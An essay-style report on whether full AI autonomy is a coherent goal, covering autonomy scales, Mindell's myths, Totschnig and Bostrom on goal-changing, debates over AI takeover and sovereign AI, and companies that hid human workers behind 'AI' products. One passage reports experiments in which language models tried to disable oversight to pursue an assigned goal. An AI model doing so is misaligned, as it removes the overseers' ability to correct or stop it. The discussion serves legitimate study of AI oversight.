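# Is full AI autonomy a coherent design goal, or does it always move human work elsewhere?

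## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

In the everyday sense, an autonomous machine does its work without a person steering it. Engineers have applied the term to spacecraft, submarines, military drones, cars and, in the last few years, software. Most of these machines have also involved people the user never meets, such as operators at a distant console, engineers who plan the next day's moves, and workers who label the data from which the software learns. Some researchers think these people will no longer be needed once the machine is good enough. Others think they are a permanent part of how such machines work, and that automation only moves them to other places in the process. Who is right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "autonomous" means.

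The newest machines to be called autonomous are AI agents. The field has no agreed definition of an AI agent, so this report uses a working one: an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, and not only by answering questions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by who directs the process, and requires that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) choose its own steps and tools. A program that always sends a language model through the same five steps could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study by Shome and colleagues, in which participants were unsure of their own role when they worked with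 an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over.

Two other terms are central to the dispute. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people they act for intend or value. A human-machine system is a machine together with the people, procedures and infrastructure that its results depend on. For example, an airliner with its autopilot is a machine, and it forms a human-machine system together with its pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and checklists.

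### Able to act and free to act

The Greek roots of "autonomy" mean self-governance, but in everyday speech people use the word in two ways. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes them. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, as when we call an elderly person who still lives alone autonomous. Self-directedness is a machine's freedom to act without outside control, whether or not it can act well, as when we call a self-governing region autonomous. A machine can have either quality without the other.

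NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do, because a mistake on Mars would have been too damaging. Instead, a sizeable team of engineers directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, where people hold a machine back from things it could do competently. The opposite mismatch is over-trust, where people let a machine run freely in a situation it can't handle. Over-trust is more frightening, but under-reliance means people have to do work the machine could have done.

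(There is a difficulty here. To call NASA's caution a mismatch, one has to know how capable the rovers really were, and the engineers could hardly find that out without risking a rover.)

A machine that is both highly capable and largely free can still cause trouble if the people around it do not understand it. Woods, one of the article's four authors, calls this "strong silent automation", in which the machine gives its operators no signals that would let them predict what it will do next or step in when it goes wrong.

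A thermostat scores well on both counts, since it needs no help and nobody supervises it, but only because its task is tiny. An ordinary home thermostat would lose this independence if it were installed outdoors in Antarctica or if its calibration drifted. Self-sufficiency is always relative to operating conditions, meaning the tasks, places and circumstances for which the makers designed and tested the machine. A claim that a machine is self-sufficient is therefore incomplete unless it names those conditions.

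Bradshaw and colleagues go further and call "autonomous system" a misnomer, since no machine or person can perform competently in every situation. Even a Navy SEAL, whom most people would consider highly autonomous, depends on his team, and the team depends on the rest of the Navy. They are right, but their argument rules out only one of at least four meanings of "full" autonomy, competence in every situation. Hardly anyone who wants a driverless truck wants it to do unrelated jobs too. The argument does not rule out a machine that does one large and useful job alone, within conditions its makers have stated honestly, as a thermostat already does on a very small scale.

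### Scales of autonomy

If autonomy comes in degrees, they can be numbered. The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

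People later read this as a ladder, with each rung harder to engineer than the last and full autonomy at the top. By 2012, groups across the US armed forces had spent considerable time and money on plans based on this reading. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended that they stop planning this way.

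Part of the case was that the planners had misread their source, treating Sheridan's levels as milestones when they were a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. A mission also consists of many functions that run at once and change over time, and each can divide the work between human and machine differently. A drone that holds its course unaided while a person studies its video is at two levels at once. Bradshaw and colleagues, responding to the Board, added that the levels cannot always be put in order, because a machine may be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation, and one number cannot record both.

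The Board's remaining complaint was that planners who aimed at the next level of autonomy thought about the computer's functions and forgot the joint work of computer and crew. The resulting designs were brittle. When these machines, which were meant to save labour, met conditions that nobody had planned for, the services added staff to fill the gaps.

The task force complained that the services were underusing proven functions, such as automatic take-off and landing, and it expected well-designed autonomy to save manpower. Because it supported automation, its conclusion that there are "no fully autonomous systems just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers" carries some weight. But its report and the article by Bradshaw and colleagues are not independent sources, because the Board drew on Woods's earlier research and the article draws on the Board's report.

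Despite the advice to drop levels, AI agents now have scales of their own. The scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is unusual because each level is named after the role left to the user.

| Level | The user is | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | an operator | plans and runs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | a collaborator | shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time |
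| 3 | a consultant | gives feedback and direction, and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | an approver | supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | an observer | reads the activity logs, and can only switch the agent off |

To show that the level of autonomy is a choice, Feng and colleagues imagine giving one agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level, asking it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out. At level 1, the user decides where to look and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, revises it when the user objects, and checks its references with the user. At level 5, the user makes the request and gets back a finished report with code and charts. The agent has the same abilities at each level, but its developers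 change how much it may do before a person gets involved.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, which amounts to self-directedness. A capable agent, like the Mars rover, can have little of it, while a weak agent, like the thermostat, can have a lot if its task is simple. But the test they propose measures self-sufficiency, or what an agent can do unaided. They would run an agent on test tasks with no help, add help step by step until it succeeds, and assign the level from the least help it needed. A very able agent whose developers had told it to ask before every step could come out at level 5 on the test and level 4 or lower in use.

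All five levels are named after a person's role, so the scale describes people as much as machines. Moving an agent from level 2 to level 4 changes the person's role from colleague to approver, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the approver reads what arrives. The scale also covers only the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the request, and who may be another AI agent. It leaves out anyone else whose work the result depends on, such as a contractor who checks the output before the customer sees it, so an agent could be at level 5 for its user and still depend on many other people.

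### Mindell's three myths

David Mindell, an MIT historian of engineering and a pilot, generalized from cases like these in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, which names three myths. The first, linear progress, is that machines evolve from direct human control to remote control and then to full autonomy. The second, replacement, is that machines take over human jobs one for one, when in practice automation tends to make the task more complex and often increases the workload or shifts it around. The third, full autonomy, is that robots can operate entirely on their own. Mindell argues that automation "transforms but does not eliminate" the human involvement a task requires.

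Mindell argues from history rather than first principles, citing "40 years' worth of examples" in MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015). Apollo's planners at first expected the flights to the moon to be fully automatic, with the astronauts as passengers. Instead, the astronauts handled many critical functions, including the landings, and the computer gave them finer control. Mindell places Apollo near a "perfect 5" on Sheridan's ten-point scale. Airliners can land themselves in some circumstances, but their pilots make constant small corrections and catch air traffic controllers' mistakes.

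Engineers long expected fully automatic submersibles to be the next step. Mindell found that, as communications improved, the vehicles worked better with even a little human contact. In *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015), a review that covers Mindell's book, Goldberg reports that robotic submarines on fibre-optic cables are more agile than crewed ones and can explore for longer. People still steer these submarines remotely.

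These cases are evidence against linear progress, because three fields had the technology to remove people and used it to change their roles instead. But the cases all involve expensive craft, dangerous places and highly trained crews, and they predate today's AI agents. New cases could still undermine an argument based on forty years of examples. Mindell used that argument to make a forecast about driverless cars, which later events can test. Bradshaw and colleagues also made a testable forecast in 2013, when they expected even the brightest machine agents to stay limited in generality for the foreseeable future. That premise is already weaker now that one agent can browse, write code and draft a report in a single run.

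Mindell's second argument looks much like one from first principles, despite what he told his interviewer. He writes that a machine operating with no human direction would be useless, and that "only a rock is truly autonomous". He made the same point more gently in a 2017 interview with MIT News, saying that people who call full autonomy the only way to go overlook the human intentions built into even the most autonomous systems, and the infrastructure around them. This argument is about what machines are for, so no new machine could refute it, but it also doesn't help much in estimating how many people a machine needs at a given time.

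### The redistribution claim

The redistribution claim is that automation moves human work to other people, places and times rather than removing it. This nearly follows from rejecting the myths of replacement and full autonomy. If automating a task changes the human work around it, and no machine operates entirely without such work, then people must still do that work somewhere.

If automation never eliminates human work, some work always remains, but not necessarily as much as before. A firm that replaces a hundred drivers with three remote assistants has moved some human work and removed a great deal, and Mindell's third myth would still be a myth. He seems to accept that automation can reduce human work, since he thinks it reasonable to hope that technology will reduce drivers' workload.

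Bradshaw and colleagues offer a stronger argument, the law of stretched systems, which they take from Woods and Erik Hollnagel. When a tool makes work more efficient, people use the gain to demand more, faster or more complicated work, so the load on the staff does not fall. This convincingly explains why people stay busy when their tools improve, but it also does not quite show that autonomy always moves human work elsewhere. A crew that flies twice as many missions in the same hours is as busy as before, but each mission now takes half the human work. Bradshaw and colleagues also concede that there is a good case for minimal human involvement in some industrial manufacturing jobs.

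The redistribution claim has a modest version (some human work always remains, and it moves) and a bold one (about as much remains as before). The modest version is plausible on this evidence. Testing the bold one requires counting the human work in each case, and Mindell's book supplies the questions to ask: where are the people, which people are they, what are they doing, and when? The last question is easy to forget, but a person who labelled training data two years ago did part of the work that the machine appears to do alone today.

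Whether an AI agent is autonomous determines what alignment work has to make safe. If the agent is self-sufficient and self-directed across its operating conditions, it is enough to examine the agent, and a well-aligned one gives good results. If the results also depend on an approver, a maintenance crew and a set of procedures, a well-aligned agent can still be part of a system that does harm.

Feng and colleagues give an example from AI companies' safety frameworks, some of which treat the ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of heightened risk. Suppose a level 5 agent earns the money and a level 4 agent fails the test because it stops and waits for approval. The level 4 agent would appear much safer, even if it needed only one click from its user to continue. In that case the two agents carry about the same risk, and how much safer the level 4 agent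 is depends on how carefully the user reads before clicking.

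## Is full autonomy a coherent thing to aim for?

"Full autonomy" could mean any of four things. The most modest is bounded autonomy, which means the machine needs no help with a stated task, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Universal autonomy means it needs no help with any task, under any conditions, for any length of time. Material independence means it relies on nobody else for energy, parts, repairs or information. Having self-chosen ends means it decides for itself which goals to pursue for their own sake.

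A goal can be self-contradictory, unachievable, or something no designer would want, and it can have one of these faults without the others. A perpetual-motion machine, for example, involves no logical contradiction, and plenty of people have wanted one, but physics rules it out.

| Reading | Is it consistent? | Is it attainable? | Could a designer want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | Yes | Yes, and it is common | Yes |
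| Universal autonomy | Yes, leaving out tasks that need a person by definition | No, though machines can get closer | Yes, as a direction |
| Material independence | Yes, if it means independence from people | In part, so far | In remote places, but hardly for information about what people want |
| Self-chosen ends | Probably | Disputed | Only if the designer does not need a particular job done |

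### What each reading would take

Bounded autonomy can be real even when people have done a lot of work to make it possible. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig points out in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that factory robots perform delicate tasks reliably because people have carefully prepared their surroundings. Sometimes there is no alternative to bounded autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues describe NASA's Remote Agent, software for directing uncrewed spacecraft on distant missions. Its designers left people out of the control loop because a signal to Earth and back would take too long in an emergency.

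Bounded autonomy is too easy to achieve under narrow conditions, so the significance of any claim to it depends on the conditions attached. For example, a car on a straight, empty road may be fully autonomous in this sense for the next two seconds.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents on a six-level scale of autonomy. At the top level, universal autonomy, a system performs all tasks without oversight or control. The paper adapts this scale from one for vehicles, whose top level covers driving under all conditions. Taken literally, "all tasks" includes getting a patient's informed consent, which nobody can do without the patient. Excluding such tasks makes the idea coherent, but no machine comes close to achieving it.

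Roboticists have built robots with limited material independence. Barandiaran's draft paper *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* notes that researchers have often called a robot autonomous if it works in the real world without an external energy supply, and argues for a deeper sense, in which the system maintains itself. Antonio Chella gives two examples, neither of which makes its own spare parts, in a commentary in Duch, Tan and Franklin's *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (2012). Ecobot finds insects and converts them into energy. A starfish-shaped robot moves at random to build a model of its own body, and revises the model when its body is damaged.

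No machine can be independent of everything, because it needs energy from outside itself. Independence from people is possible, as it is for plants, but a machine meant to serve people needs continuing information about what they want, because they change their minds. A designer might reasonably want a Mars rover to repair itself, but if the rover received no news of what scientists on Earth now wanted to know, it would keep investigating their old questions.

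### Does "full" make sense if autonomy is relative?

Bradshaw and colleagues argue against the term "autonomous system" from two premises: competence is always competence at some task in some conditions, and full autonomy would have to be competence that doesn't depend on the task or conditions. The first premise is true, but the second is wrong even about universal autonomy, which would be competence at every task in every condition. That idea is consistent with the first premise, in the same way that a master key can open every lock in a building even though whether a key works depends on the lock.

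They reject the term on the grounds that nobody is competent in every situation. That is an empirical claim, and it makes universal autonomy unattainable rather than incoherent. AI agents now take on tasks their developers never specified, so the range of situations machines can handle has grown, but nobody has shown that this range is unlimited.

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi raised a different problem in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), where he argued that autonomy is a relation. In a commentary published by Duch and colleagues, he explained that one thing is autonomous from another with respect to some particular matter. A hospital robot can be autonomous from its operator in planning a route but not in deciding whether it may leave the building. On this view, calling a machine autonomous without saying from whom, or in what,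 is like calling someone "taller" without saying than whom. The word "full" seems to add to the problem because it suggests that those details no longer matter.

We can easily answer the objection by specifying whom the machine is autonomous from, and in what. "Autonomous from everyone in everything" makes sense, just as "taller than everyone" does. But Castelfranchi's account shows why this would be hard to achieve, since a machine often gains independence from one party by becoming dependent on another. A delivery robot might stop needing its operator by downloading a detailed map, but it would then need the mapmakers. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) make the related point that organisations limit an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources. A machine would need material independence as well as skill to be autonomous from everyone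 at once.

Castelfranchi also separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. Roughly, an agent with executive autonomy chooses how and when to carry out a goal someone else has set, while an agent with motivational autonomy acts on its own goals. Nearly everything engineers sell as autonomy is executive. For example, an autonomous taxi chooses which lane to use on the way to the passenger's destination.

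### Can a designed machine have ends of its own?

Totschnig finds the engineers' use of "autonomy" oddly weak. Philosophers since Kant have used the word for the ability to give oneself the law, which includes choosing one's own goals. Totschnig calls this full autonomy and argues that an AI could have it in principle, though he doesn't suggest that anyone could build such an AI today.

A simple argument against full autonomy is that a designed machine cannot have ends of its own. On this view, its final ends begin with its designers, who either write them in or set up the training that produces them, and an end that began with someone else is not one's own.

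The second premise would rule out autonomy for people too, since they get their ends from their genes, their parents and the culture around them. A woman who became a nurse because her mother was one may still have made nursing her own, presumably because she could examine that commitment and drop it if she found it lacking. If that is the right test, a machine's autonomy depends on whether it could revise its ends, not on where they came from.

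Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, have held that a rational machine would not. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it.
3. Therefore a rational agent will never change its final goal.

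(Even if this is sound, it shows only that such a machine would decline to change its ends. Someone who would never leave their spouse is still free to.)

An obvious objection to the finality argument is that people do change their final goals. Someone may give years to a political cause and then abandon it for their family. Defenders of the argument answer that evolution has left people with competing drives and no truly final goal, whereas a properly built machine can have one. Totschnig grants that this answer has some force, but he thinks the argument wrongly assumes that an agent's final goal is separate from its understanding of the world.

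Meaning is one connection between the two. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that has the goal of making paper clips and turns the whole universe into them. Totschnig, following the philosopher Steve Petersen, asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once there is no paper left to clip. More precise wording does not settle such questions for good, because every technical term depends on other terms and on a scientific theory that may turn out to be wrong. If a nineteenth-century physicist had left instructions about the aether, a substance whose existence later physicists rejected, his successors would have to choose between what he meant then and what he would have meant had he known better. Lawyers have argued for generations over the same choice when interpreting constitutions.

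This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that a machine can choose its own ends. A machine that learns may come to apply its goal in ways its makers never foresaw, and they will then have effectively lost control of what the goal means. Totschnig counts that as full autonomy, but the machine is still pursuing the goal it was given, just as a judge who reads an old law in a surprising way is still trying to follow the law.

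Totschnig calls his remaining argument incontrovertible, but it is the weaker of the two. He argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal needs some value to justify it, and would therefore adopt only goals it found valid. The last step doesn't follow. A machine could understand that goals call for justification without being moved to look for one, just as a con artist may understand exactly why fraud is wrong and carry on. Bostrom denies this step when he holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

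Totschnig concludes that people can drop both the fear of a paper-clip machine and the hope of a superhuman AI under human control. His argument from meaning weakens the hope but does much less to dispel the fear, since a machine that reinterprets its goal might settle on something just as bad.

The idea of choosing one's own goals is probably consistent, and nobody has shown that a machine could not do it. It is harder to see why anyone would deliberately build one that does.

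### Building something that may walk away

A designer who builds something for a purpose intends it to serve that purpose. Leaving it free to drop the purpose seems to mean giving up that intention, so a designer who wants both appears to want contradictory things.

People often hope for an outcome while leaving someone else free to choose otherwise, and there is no contradiction in that. A couple can raise their daughter in the hope that she will take over the farm and still want her to be free to refuse. The founders of a charity can hope its mission lasts and still write a clause into its constitution that lets their successors change it. They would contradict themselves only if they also wanted a guarantee of the outcome they hoped for.

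Most buyers of machines want something close to a guarantee that the machine will do its job. A hospital that buys a robot to deliver medicines doesn't want one that might pursue other goals. Castelfranchi treats acting on someone's behalf as a special case for artificial agents, but commercially it is the ordinary case. An agent can have a lot of executive autonomy and still work for the hospital. If it also has motivational autonomy, it works for the hospital only as long as its own goals happen to favour that. So letting a machine choose its own goals is a coherent aim for someone who wants to create an independent being, but self-defeating for someone who wants the medicines delivered.

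The comparison with parents is also only partly comforting, because a machine doesn't come with the same safeguards. A daughter who turns down the farm is one person among billions, with recognisably human wants, and people will choose the charity's new mission. The lack of these safeguards is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make full autonomy a contradictory goal.

### Can an unreachable limit guide design?

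Supporters of universal autonomy can admit that nobody will reach it and still argue that engineers should work toward it. Engineers have benefited from unreachable limits before. No real heat engine can match the ideal efficiency that Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824, but designers still judge engines against it.

Carnot's limit is useful because engineers can calculate how far they are from it, and because, other things being equal, getting closer to it means wasting less fuel. Universal autonomy is a worse guide. Nobody has a list of all tasks and conditions, so nobody can measure how far a machine is from it, and making a machine better at working alone can make it worse at working with others. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a US Navy programme that began from the belief that more autonomous machines would let large ships sail with smaller crews. They call this shortsighted because, on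 a team with shifting goals, a colleague who does every task perfectly alone but cannot coordinate with anyone is a nuisance.

The Navy example doesn't count against working alone where no team is nearby, as on a distant spacecraft. Engineers could solve the measurement problem by replacing "any task" with a long published list of tasks and conditions that they extend every year. But then they would be aiming for bounded autonomy with ever wider bounds, which is a good goal and probably what most of them meant.

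### Sovereigns and extrapolated wishes

Some alignment theorists have considered machines that would act indefinitely without asking anyone's permission. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared several kinds of very powerful AI. An oracle answers questions, and a genie carries out one command and then waits for the next. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives in the world.

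A sovereign would have about as much self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as a machine can have. But its makers would choose its final goal, and the plan works only if the machine keeps that goal forever. This is close to the opposite of what Kant meant by autonomy. Nobody could overrule the machine, so its makers would in a sense have decided for everyone else when they chose its goal.

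Hardly anyone would trust themselves to write down such a goal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those improved wishes agreed. In his example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would ask for box B if he knew.

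Yudkowsky's scheme was meant partly to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, and in one sense it does, because human wishes settle what happens. But the wishes that count are the ones people would have under better conditions, and people alive now might not recognise them. Some people would write the procedure for extrapolating wishes, while everyone else would contribute mainly as evidence about what humans want. The machine would need that evidence, so it would not be materially independent either.

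Totschnig's argument from meaning applies to both proposals, because both need a final goal that stays the same while the machine's understanding of it improves. In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom acknowledged that a mature AI would likely understand its final value quite differently from its programmers, and that how to make sure the difference was benign "remains an open question". Yudkowsky's proposal handles this better than a fixed list of values would, because it is meant to capture how people would change their minds as they learned more. But a machine would also have to interpret the phrases "knew more" and "the people they wished to be". The proposal is coherent in that it describes something a machine could do, but it is much less clear whether anyone could tell that the machine was doing it correctly.

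### Undesirable is not the same as incoherent

Three papers from 2025 argue against full autonomy for AI, but none bases its argument on the idea being incoherent. Opposing its development would make little sense if it could not exist. The papers also use "full autonomy" in different senses.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". This is the highest of five levels. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At all four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes new code can open security holes that the developers never thought of.

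Mitchell and colleagues assess how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and conclude that risks to people rise as users give up control. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and only human cross-checking revealed the error. Their assessment rests on careful reasoning rather than measurement. Their conclusion that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit is stronger than their analysis supports, because they also judge that assistance, efficiency and relevance could improve as autonomy grows.

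AI agents now routinely write and run new code. Whether they are fully autonomous under this definition depends on how strictly one reads "beyond predefined constraints", since their developers usually limit which files and websites they can reach. Either way, what Mitchell and colleagues oppose is close enough to existing products that the argument has to be about whether building it is wise.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject universal autonomy as a goal because the principal, the person or group the agent acts for, would lose control. They allow an exception for a robustly aligned system with significantly limited capabilities and wholly contained effects on the world. The exception is odd for a system that can do all tasks, because it describes bounded autonomy, such as that of a program that plays games inside a simulation.

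They rate an agent's efficacy separately from its autonomy. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. An agent with minor powers in the physical world gets the same efficacy rating as one with intermediate powers that can act only through people. This is more useful for judging risk than a simple rule that more autonomy means more danger, because an unsupervised agent in a sandbox may be less worrying than a closely supervised one at a power station.

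Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* against AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight, which is what they mean by full autonomy. They list "full AI autonomy unattainable" among the counterarguments to their position, since there would be no need to warn against something impossible, and they answer it with Totschnig's paper.

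Adewumi and colleagues also cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues on advanced language models as evidence that AI systems have already begun to change their goals. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say the models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. This is alarming, but it is evidence for the opposite conclusion, because a model that disables oversight to reach its assigned goal has kept that goal, much as one would expect from the finality argument.

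Several of Adewumi and colleagues' 12 arguments, including those about biased decisions, job losses and users' blind trust, also apply to AI systems that pursue only the goals people set, so they are reasons for human oversight in general. On jobs, the researchers say it would be humane to keep a layer of human oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable. The human role would then remain because people chose to keep it, whether or not the system could work without it.

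### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about what people should hand over to AI. On November 25, the news site Axios published Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Mills reported a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. She also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would want AI to take over decisions that affect lives and safety. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

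Rival executives had already spoken against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with such a "handover". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he said the reporting had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes letting AI govern society, and thinks it should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes even if another arrangement would be more efficient.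 His view on letting AI complete whole tasks is mixed. He gave the examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, and said greater automation would often be desirable and could save many lives. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

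Nobody in this exchange called the handover incoherent, and nearly everyone opposed it in public. But some people in the industry expect it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule over people and hopes it will be benevolent. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but better than everyone dying.

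Amodei's distinction is sound. A person who gives an AI agent a task has chosen the end and left the agent to find the means, which is bounded autonomy. An AI that governed would decide which ends a society pursues, and would be much closer to Bostrom's sovereign. Still, some of Amodei's earlier remarks are hard to place on either side of this line. In a 2024 essay he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. Distributing resources is in one sense a task, but it is also a large part of what governments do.

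AI research is another hard case. Amodei gives writing software as an example of a task, and The Straits Times reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's codebase in September. Some of that software goes into building the next model. Amodei makes an exception for this work and wants people to keep supervising it, because AI that builds its own successors could improve too fast for people to control or adapt to.

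The effects of delegating separate tasks can also add up. If AI agents drafted a ministry's budget, checked it and carried it out, the minister would still hold office and sign the papers, but she might no longer understand them. No one would have decided to let AI govern, and each task might have passed Amodei's test. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that this kind of loss of understanding is his biggest fear. In remarks that Castro quotes, he predicts that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.

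## Which "autonomous" products were secretly worked by people?

Several companies have described a product as automatic while people did some or all of its work. In principle, anyone can test a claim of bounded autonomy by giving the machine its task under the stated conditions and seeing whether it needs help, but the tester may not see the people helping.

Some of these hidden workers filled in for software that the company hoped to finish later. Others checked the output of software that mostly worked, or produced examples for training it. In a few cases the concealment was also fraud, or prosecutors say it was. Any of these arrangements can involve fraud, because fraud depends on what the seller tells customers and investors.

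### The chess player in the cabinet

In 1770 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Habsburg court in Vienna a machine that seemed to play chess. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress, later known as the Turk, sat behind a large cabinet with a chessboard on top and moved the pieces with its left arm. Before a game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to show the audience clockwork and empty space.

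A strong chess player hid inside the cabinet on a sliding seat, shifting from side to side as Kempelen opened and closed the doors in a fixed order. Each chess piece had a magnet in its base that attracted a bit of metal hanging under its square, so the player could follow the game from below. He repeated the moves on his own small board by candlelight and worked the figure's arm with levers.

The Mechanical Turk toured Europe and America for about 85 years. In *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor discusses why people believed in it. She cites Charles Michael Carroll, who wrote a book about the Turk and thought the industrial revolution had prepared audiences for it. Inventors kept building machines that did previously unthinkable things, and people had no obvious reason to rule out one that played chess. Carroll thought the pace of change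 had made room for "some mystification and much charlatanism".

While the Turk was still touring, some writers guessed that a person was secretly operating it. The games couldn't prove this, since a real chess machine could have made the same moves. The son of its last owner published a full explanation only in 1857, after a fire had destroyed the machine.

### A shopping app and a drive-through

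Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018. The company promised that, after a single tap, its shopping app would buy goods from any online shop by choosing the size, entering the address and card details, and confirming the order. Saniger told investors that AI did all of this except in a few unusual cases. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand, and people in Romania also handled orders, according to Morris (2025).

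Nate did have some AI, which Saniger had acquired from another company and hired data scientists to develop, but according to the indictment it never completed purchases consistently. Prosecutors say he hid this from most of his staff by restricting access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate and calling the figures a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million, partly because of his claims about AI. Saniger is presumed innocent unless proven guilty.

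Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that took orders at the drive-through. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 it told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found that this was false. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes how an order went through the first version of Presto's own system:

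1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. A worker at a distant site, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
3. Software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

A worker entered every order. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, workers still entered about 70 percent.

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95 percent, but that rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. Even by that measure, Presto later disclosed an average of 85 percent for its own technology, with 95 percent or more at only some restaurants. On Castelfranchi's view that autonomy is always autonomy from someone, the system was largely autonomous from restaurant staff but still wholly dependent on people abroad. In January 2023 one executive objected internally that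 investors did not know the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto explained its reliance on workers in filings from October to December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In January 2025, the SEC ordered Presto to commit no further violations but imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. That month, Presto (2025) announced $18 million of new capital and said it would continue selling voice AI to drive-throughs as a private company.

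Even sellers may not know how much of the work people do. Until September 2022, the only voice system Presto supplied to restaurants was made by another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives knew that people supported that system to some extent, but the SEC found that they lacked a detailed understanding of how much.

### Just Walk Out

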